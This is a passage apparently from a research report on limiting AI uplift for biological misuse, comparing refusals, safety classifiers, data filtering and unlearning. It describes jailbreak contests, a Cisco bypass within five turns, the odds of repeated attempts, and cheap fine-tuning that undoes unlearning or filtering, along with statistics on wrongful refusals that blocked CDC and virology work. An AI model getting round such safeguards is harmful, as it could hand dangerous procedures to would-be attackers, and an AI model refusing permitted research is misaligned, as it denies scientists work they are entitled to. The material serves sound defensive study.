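A more direct approach is to run the same model with and without browsing, and with more or less reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for most of these combinations on general tests. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much working it writes out. The larger model's results on two sets of difficult questions were:

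| Test | Tools | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | No | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 68.1% | 73.5% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many subjects) | No | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 9.1% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high added 13 points on GPQA, while tools added at most one. On Humanity's Last Exam, higher effort added about 10 points, and tools added about four at both low and high effort. Reasoning effort made the larger difference on both tests, whereas one might expect tools to matter more if uplift comes from retrieving known procedures.

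How much browsing helps depends largely on the questions. GPQA's questions were written to be "Google-proof", so browsing has little chance to help. On short factual questions, OpenAI reports in its system card for ChatGPT agent that o3 did better with browsing than without, reaching 95.4% accuracy on one test. Finding a known procedure may be more like answering short factual questions, whereas working out why it failed may be more like answering GPQA questions. Neither test measures laboratory troubleshooting, so the scores can't show how much browsing or reasoning contributes to it.

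Results from the smaller gpt-oss model provide some evidence that reasoning and search work together. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised its score by 2.1 points at low reasoning effort and by 6.4 points at high effort, nearly to the larger model's level. If better reasoning made its searches more useful, capping reasoning would also make the model worse at finding procedures. But the larger model shows no such pattern, and the tools include code execution as well as a browser, so the extra gain may not come from retrieval.

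Low effort is also an imperfect stand-in for a reasoning cap. It shortens the model's reasoning without changing what the model has learned, and writing more steps may help it recall facts as well as draw inferences. The effect of low effort also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, the larger model scored 53.0 at low effort and 57.6 at high effort. Advising someone about their own symptoms is arguably closer to adapting a procedure than answering an exam question is, and the model kept most of its performance with much less reasoning. On the harder HealthBench conversations, the score rose more, from 22.8 to 30.0.

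## Refusing to give procedural content

The company running a model can stop a dangerous procedure from reaching the user, no matter how the model arrived at it. Developers of hosted models do this by writing a policy, training the model to follow it, running separate programs that check conversations, and reviewing the accounts of users who keep asking for such procedures.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

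The policy has to separate general science from procedural content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach, which starts from a list of plain-English rules called a constitution. The paper's example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals, purifying them or producing them in larger amounts. The list of permitted subjects is meant to keep the filter from refusing too much.

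Some refusal rules depend on who is asking. SecureBio sorts the 542 prompts in its BioTIER refusal test into three groups. Models should refuse 249 for everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and models should answer those only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are borderline, and models should always answer them.

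The developer then trains the model on example requests so that it learns which to refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's biology examples come from real conversations, invented ones and mixtures of the two, and cover a range of dangerous organisms and high-risk laboratory work. The model may refuse outright or give a "safe completion", an answer that stays within the policy but leaves part of the question unanswered.

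Classifiers, separate models trained only to recognise forbidden content, provide another check. In Anthropic's 2025 design, an input classifier read the request and an output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it. After each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off if that likelihood rose too high. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model's own refusals so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

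Finally, the developer looks at patterns of use. When an OpenAI account crosses set risk thresholds, the company may review it automatically or by hand. It can then switch the account to stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account.

### A recipe made of ordinary questions

Suppose a policy forbids bread recipes but allows food science. A model can easily refuse a request for a wholemeal loaf recipe, but a user could ask how much water wholemeal flour absorbs, how warm dough should be for yeast to grow, what dough looks like when it has risen enough, and how hot the middle of a loaf must get. Each answer is a general fact from a food science textbook, and together they make up most of a recipe. A filter that checks one answer at a time would allow them all.

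Blocking all questions about yeast and temperature would also block brewers, pizza makers and biology students. A filter that reads the whole conversation makes fewer of these mistakes, because few brewers also ask about the inside of a loaf. But it still needs a threshold for when the questions add up to a recipe. Refusing at the second question will turn away many innocent people, but by the fourth the user already has most of the answer.

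Refusing to give the full recipe still helps, because a user must already know roughly what baking involves to ask those four questions. If a model provides uplift mainly by surfacing known procedures, a user who has to collect the pieces and put them in order loses part of that uplift even when the model supplies every piece, and a novice loses more than an experienced baker does.

In SecureBio's tests of 52 models, the questions that the most cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to a dangerous subject, and few were about plainly harmless biology. Developers can reduce such errors by defining more precisely what to refuse. When Google added refusals in its programming interface, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more on dangerous prompts without answering fewer harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on these tests, concludes that stricter refusals in high-risk areas need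 not make models less useful for biology in general. Refusal rates also change quickly. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive on the same dangerous prompts during the three months when SecureBio was finishing the study.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their successor

Anthropic built its classifiers to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. They argue that a novice gets significant uplift only if the model reliably gives detailed, correct answers to most of the questions that come up.

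The classifiers were trained on harmful and harmless conversations that a model without refusal training wrote based on the constitution. These conversations were then translated, reworded and combined with known kinds of jailbreak so that the classifiers would recognise the same content in different forms.

In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype guarded model, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody obtained more than six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

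A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in light of the request. The older design had missed conversations in which the harm was visible only when the two were read together. The change increased the computation needed for checking by about 50%, so the researchers put a lighter check in front, a probe that applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe screens every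 exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because it never blocks an exchange itself, the researchers could make it oversensitive without annoying users.

| Measure | 2025 design | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers read | Request and answer separately | Answer together with request |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% |
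| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the newer system, and no universal jailbreak. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The public contest on the older system produced one universal jailbreak. The comparison is approximate because the figures for the older system come from two versions of it.

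One weakness is too few for a firm comparison. If the successor were no better than the older design, we would expect about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in wrongful refusals and cost is much more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of known jailbreaks therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked.

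Getting past the filter can also make the answers worse. Two jailbreaks that worked on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A novice who got past the filter this way might receive a faulty procedure and not know it. However, GPQA requires a model to reason through hard questions, and jailbreaks may reduce its ability to reproduce a well-known procedure by less. The test doesn't show how much less.

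A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if a user can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 4.4% chance of working, independently of the others. After five attempts the user has about a 20% chance of at least one success, and after 16 the chance is slightly better than even. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and a strong filter may block every variation on a bad idea. But because repeated attempts can raise the odds this much, classifiers need to be combined with account review. A company that closes an account after a few flagged requests prevents many of the later attempts, unless the user opens another account.

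### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High in biology and chemistry. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about the policy categorizes the answer and blocks it if it is high-risk. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer while it checks further.

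OpenAI's own tests of the model without these outer checks give the following scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Type of biology request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use: safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless: no wrongful refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

In SecureBio's test, the safeguarded Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, though this was up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the change to Gemini, this improvement hurt legitimate users, because Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, which would explain part of the gap between 82.9% and OpenAI's near-perfect scores.

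Anthropic has taken another approach with its leading model, Fable. It hands most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, an older model considered safer in those fields, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report republished by the Irish Times. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. This limits both the procedures users can obtain and the problem-solving ability available to them in the two subjects, so it overlaps with a reasoning cap.

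Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the company also vets users who want access to advanced capabilities.

### Why the retrieval view favours refusals

If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, refusals can cover both procedures the model has learned and procedures it finds on the web. A developer can also revise a refusal policy after release, whereas removing the knowledge means changing the model.

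Known procedures are also easier to filter. Sharma and colleagues judged whether an answer was dangerous by comparing it with a list of details that a full answer should contain, and such a list can be written only when an answer already exists. A classifier trained on examples of known methods may fail to recognise a new one, but if misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, new methods are a small part of the danger.

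The retrieval view also implies that refusals have to be more reliable than developers now require, because one complete procedure may be most of what a user needs, and closing the account afterwards does not take it back. OpenAI writes that it is less worried about a single response slipping past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks rests on a similar assumption. OpenAI could answer the retrieval view by arguing that a biological attack involves many separate procedures, so even a user who only needs to find them must get past the safeguards many times.

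Refusals can also block help with adapting a procedure, so they would be useful even if the retrieval view were wrong. A good refusal record is therefore little evidence for that view. OpenAI restricts troubleshooting of some dangerous laboratory work for ordinary users. On its test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63.3%, but would have scored 90% if every refusal or incomplete safe answer had counted as correct. This means Astra withheld a full answer on at least a quarter of the questions, many of which concerned practical problems that come up after someone has a procedure.

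For agents, the checks must also cover commands sent to other software. Checking web pages before the model reads them is a separate safeguard.

### When the content was already public

Two newspaper investigations in 2026 found that chatbots still gave dangerous answers. In April, the New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, based partly on biosecurity experts' conversations with chatbots they were testing. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the investigation, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm.

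If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, supplying public material can still cause harm, because users might not have found it alone. A chatbot that supplies a public procedure can raise the share of users who have it by at most 10 percentage points if 90% would have found it anyway, but by up to 90 points if only 10% would have. To show that an answer was harmless, a company would need evidence about what users find without the model.

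The companies' own safeguards also suggest that public information isn't always harmless. They train models to withhold some of it, presumably because they think a convenient answer adds something to a search. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one of the chatbots, told the Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A search engine is less likely to do that, and a novice would probably overlook even more questions than Relman did.

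Some of the reported answers may not have been retrieval. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared a conversation in which Claude gave a recipe for what the Times described as a novel toxin. If the recipe was new, its contents weren't fully public, and the companies' reply doesn't cover it. If it was a small change to published work, it counts as adapting. The transcript alone can't show whether the recipe would work.

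The Times evidence shows that refusals sometimes fail, but it doesn't measure uplift. The people asking were specialists who knew what to probe for, and there was no comparison group using ordinary search. Experts quoted in the article said an attack would take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts only after the users had the answers. These conversations are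 closer to the misuse that the retrieval view describes, though they don't show how many of the users meant harm or could have found the same guides elsewhere.

Digital Trends, also summarising the Journal, reports that researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. Cisco's result is compatible with Anthropic's low rates, which measure how often an attack works across most of a set of hard questions. Getting one potentially dangerous answer is much easier, and on the retrieval view one answer may be enough.

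### The cost to legitimate users

Wrongful refusals fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles what the filter blocks, so a filter that most users hardly notice can seriously obstruct virologists. At a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles a million harmless requests refuses 500 of them. If 2,000 of the million requests (an invented figure) concerned sensitive biology, and all the wrongful refusals fell within that group, a quarter of the group's requests would be refused.

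The Journal reported that during a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen. OpenAI executives were reportedly reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on them. That reluctance may have contributed to the dangerous answers described in the same investigation.

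Developers are responding with access programmes for vetted users. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, life-science organisations can apply to receive some dual-use answers that are unavailable to the public. OpenAI verifies the institution and reviews its intended use. It also monitors approved users and still blocks the highest-risk requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous biological material.

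OpenAI's cybersecurity programme shows how much difference vetting can make. Defenders demonstrate that software flaws can be exploited in order to decide which to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for such demonstrations with ordinary access and 92% with vetted access. Even with vetted access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. A biology programme that worked as well would let a developer refuse procedures to the public while still providing them to public-health agencies.

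Vetting also has weaknesses. Someone could steal an approved account, or an approved user could go beyond the agreed work, and OpenAI lists both among the risks it plans for in cybersecurity. A programme for organisations does little for a student or scientist without an institution. In an outbreak, even a qualifying hospital may need an answer before anyone has reviewed its application, so health agencies would have to enrol in advance.

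### Refusals on models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling the model. In a 2026 study of open-weight models, RAND found that their capabilities were comparable to those of leading hosted models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". A user who removes the safeguards needs no jailbreak and has no account that the developer could close.

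Some open-weight models refuse little even before anyone tries to remove their refusals. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In the same tests, its biology and cybersecurity capabilities were only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Few developers of open-weight models test for the risks that come with open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* and found only one that met all four of their proposed standards.

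If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, refusals are more valuable on any one model. They are also easier to avoid by switching to another, because an open-weight model is most likely to know the same procedures as a hosted one when those procedures are public. Refusals still stop people who don't know about the alternatives or lack the skill and equipment to run them. These people are more likely to be the novices for whom a model's help in finding procedures matters most.

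Steph Guerra of RAND says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. Her team's proposed strategy, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes as nine measures, combines managed access to information with controls on materials, early detection and deterrence. Controls on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, still apply when the user's model no longer refuses requests. A developer planning an open release can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before releasing it.

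## Removing dangerous knowledge from models

Users can easily strip the refusals from an open-weight model, but restoring knowledge that the model never acquired is harder. Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the data before training, or try to suppress it afterwards through unlearning. Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model, but in most tests so far a little fine-tuning has undone it.

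### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them. They studied proxy knowledge, which is harmless biology knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for this purpose.

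Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the proxy subjects. It flags documents that contain at least two of these terms and lets the other 92% or so through. The second stage runs a classifier on each flagged document to determine whether to remove it.

In tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only around half of the documents it flagged were about the subject. The classifier is meant to keep the harmless ones from being removed.

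The researchers also tested a filter without the classifier. This "strong" filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Their "weak" filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Even the most computationally demanding version, which ran the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to training computation.

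### What the filtered models no longer knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Closed-book tests then measured how well they could answer from stored knowledge alone.

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original WMDP-Bio test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

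| Closed-book test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy knowledge, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the options were hidden, but kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may come from ruling out wrong answers. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because the filter had removed practice questions. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

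The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, on which other open-weight models of similar size score between 61% and 72%. A filter that works on a weak model might leave more dangerous knowledge in a strong one, which can learn more from the few relevant documents the filter misses.

The questions also test single facts, whereas misuse through retrieval requires a whole procedure, and no test in the study required the models to produce one. A model that can pick the right fact from four options may still be unable to write out the steps in order. If so, the multiple-choice scores understate how much filtering reduces a model's ability to supply dangerous procedures.

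### How much fine-tuning filtering withstands

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the proxy subjects. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

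The effect of filtering also lasted through fine-tuning on harmless text. Organisations often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which can accidentally undo a safeguard. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main alternative the researchers tested.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the user has suitable data.

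O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, this obstacle looks smaller in one way, because the procedures already exist in writing. But someone who has found and sorted them all no longer needs a model to retrieve them.

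Such fine-tuning would benefit people who could not do it themselves, because one skilled person could restore the knowledge and publish the altered model for anyone to download. A filter's durability therefore depends less on what an average novice can do than on whether anyone with the skill to undo it wants to do so and share the result.

### Why unlearning comes undone

Circuit breaking adds a small set of trained parameters that scramble the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, while leaving its activity on other text unchanged. Before anyone fine-tuned the models, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the options were visible. A developer who tested only the finished model would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

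In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) suggest why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model represents text as a combination of many internal features. When it reads hazardous biology, the most active features are mostly ones it also uses for ordinary text, such as features for common English words or for viruses in general. Features specific to the hazardous content are less active. Standard unlearning methods mainly change the shared features, and fine-tuning changes the same ones, so it quickly reverses the unlearning.

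The researchers measured this overlap in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on hazardous text made 34% of its analysed changes in the 50 strongest directions, and four common unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of theirs there. The researchers' own method, RepSelect, dampens these directions before each update and made only about 6% of its changes in them. Avoiding the shared features also does less harm to the model's other abilities.

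RepSelect withstood fine-tuning better than five established methods. Sondej and colleagues measured how much each method still lowered the probability of correct answers after fine-tuning meant to restore them. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of the five.

These results weaken the claim that unlearning can't last, but they don't show that it can replace filtering. For biology, Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned on 282 short texts, repeated ten times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of full papers. All methods also had to stay within a tight limit on side effects, which limited how well the established ones performed. Nobody has yet run the longer test on RepSelect.

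Developers can combine filtering with unlearning. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to prompts containing sample answers and to direct manipulation of their internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models wrong answers by generating documents full of false biology and mixing them into the last stage of training, but scores on proxy knowledge rose more often than they fell. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

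### Precise facts and general attitudes

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. Two earlier research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and much more likely to give harmful answers when given a few examples of them.

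They suggest the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. A model can be rude using words it has seen in harmless text, so removing insults from its data doesn't make rudeness impossible. But the proving time for an unusual dough might appear in only a few documents, and without them the model would have to work the answer out or guess. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, though their results and those of an earlier study of smaller models fit it.

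If they are right, filtering is well suited to removing the kind of help that matters most on the retrieval view, because procedures consist largely of precise details such as quantities, conditions and the order of steps. A model can learn general problem-solving, like rudeness, from almost any text. A filter aimed at one subject would therefore leave that skill intact, along with much of the model's ability to adapt a procedure the user already has.

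### Filtering words instead of documents

If a developer wants to remove bread recipes from training data and finds a 300-page memoir with one recipe in it, a document filter must either discard the whole memoir or keep the recipe. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

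They compared two techniques, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. It may still learn something about them, because it uses them as context when predicting the tokens that follow. In removal, a meaningless placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original. This teaches it less medicine but leaves gaps in the text.

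A token filter has to use context, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. It must also detect whole phrases made up mostly of ordinary words, such as an instruction to insert a catheter. Rathi and Radford used a larger model's internal features to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the full dataset with little compute.

Token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at science subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked open questions, they still used medical words, but rarely correctly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

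Rathi and Radford express the effect as a "compute slowdown". They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model to do equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, it would take about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model, a slowdown of about 7,000-fold. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

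The gap between 7,000 and 30 exaggerates the difference in what the models know, because extra computation brings diminishing returns. A factor of 7,000 is about 13 doublings, and 30 is about five. If each doubling reduced prediction error by 3% (an invented figure), the token-filtered model's error would be about 48% higher than an unfiltered model's, and the document-filtered model's about 16% higher. Token filtering would still be clearly better, but it would add only about three times as much error as document filtering, even though the computation factors differ by more than 200 times.

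At the largest model size, restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. The 7,000-fold figure does not apply to the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge.

### Training against the subject

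Filtering removes examples from the training data but doesn't train the model to avoid what they contain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents as negative examples. They first removed the documents that were most strongly medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of those documents.

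They measured how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level at predicting such papers. For models with about one billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
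| Document filtering with negative training steps | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of the negative steps grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The steps did little harm to general ability, and in the largest model they reduced biology ability less than token filtering did.

Even the best method lasted for only about two million tokens, or 0.01% of what the model had seen in pretraining. Document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in the test by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies define recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions requires particular facts. The models also differ in size, and medicine is a much broader subject than the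 proxy biology.

A malicious user needs to recover facts more than style, so question-answering tests are more relevant. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked performance on medical questions. The model trained with negative steps scored lower than the one trained with filtering alone throughout fine-tuning, but by the end the token-filtered model had matched it. The twentyfold advantage may therefore overstate how much better the method protects usable knowledge.

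### What happens as models grow

Commercial models are far larger than any in these studies. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is more effective in larger models, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size. A larger filtered model may still know as much about the subject as a smaller one, or more.

Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

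Filtering reduced the largest model's accuracy at predicting mutations in viral proteins and left its accuracy on other proteins almost unchanged. But from the smallest model to the largest, filtered models still made 36% of the improvement on the viral task that unfiltered models made, presumably because some of what they learned from other proteins also applies to viral ones. Retroviruses accounted for most of the filter's effect, and predictions for some other virus families hardly changed.

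Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The data was easy to obtain because the removed sequences came from a public database.

It is unclear whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. In the protein study, the training needed to recover the filtered knowledge rose with model size, even as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000, as the models grew ninefold.

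The protein results matter less if misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, because the main worry about protein models is that they could help someone design a new pathogen. But the filter's uneven effect suggests a limit that may also apply to text. A model can partly make up for missing documents by generalising from related ones, and the better it generalises, the less a filter achieves.

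### Keeping the knowledge but confining or marking it

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers, so some researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge separable. Maiwald and colleagues describe one approach, which steers what the model learns about a subject into a small set of parameters. The developer can delete those parameters before releasing the model publicly and keep the complete version for trusted users. Rathi and Radford note that this method should also tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering, because knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text may end up in the same parameters.

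*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and attaches a marker to it, a special token placed before each hazardous sentence during further training. The researchers then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The developer never supplies the marker in public use, so the model refuses by default.

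They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model, which originally scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio and 79.7% on general subjects. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score to 1.9% but lowered the general score to 47.9%, because the model refused so many harmless questions. With the marker, the scores were 17.9% and 74.2%. RMU came fairly close, with 22.9% and 72.7%.

The marker had a clearer advantage over RMU when the model wrote its own answers. The marked model refused 88% of the hazardous questions, while the RMU model refused almost none and usually gave wrong answers. Wrong answers can still contain useful details, and AI judges found actionable hazardous information in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 6.9% of the marked model's and 45% of the original's. But the marked model refused 30% of harmless virology questions, so it remained a poor assistant for virologists.

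Lee and colleagues conclude that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about what it must refuse. Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but refused general questions no more often. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

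Rathi and Radford's model had to refuse everything medical, which it could do by recognising unfamiliar words. Their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Lee and colleagues needed their model to refuse some virology questions and answer others, which requires telling the two apart. A developer can block a whole field by filtering it, but blocking only part of a field may require a model trained on both the blocked and the permitted material.

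Marking offers no protection once others have the model's parameters, and Lee and colleagues designed it only for hosted models. Deleting the parameters that hold the dangerous knowledge could work for an open release, if those parameters contain enough of it.

### Lost science and limited disclosure

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a lot of harmless text. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software. Most of the documents removed in the final training stage were scientific papers, including work on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B.

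The general test scores barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether a model has become less useful to a hepatitis researcher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests miss. They expect better classifiers to reduce the losses. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can remove a subject if the developer sets it to discard more text, but it then discards more harmless material too.

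Even with a better classifier, someone would have to decide what to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that question by designing their filter around an existing test. In practice, a developer would have to decide, for example, whether to remove a paper on how a virus spreads. It would have to do so before training, because adding a missed subject to the filter later means retraining the model from scratch.

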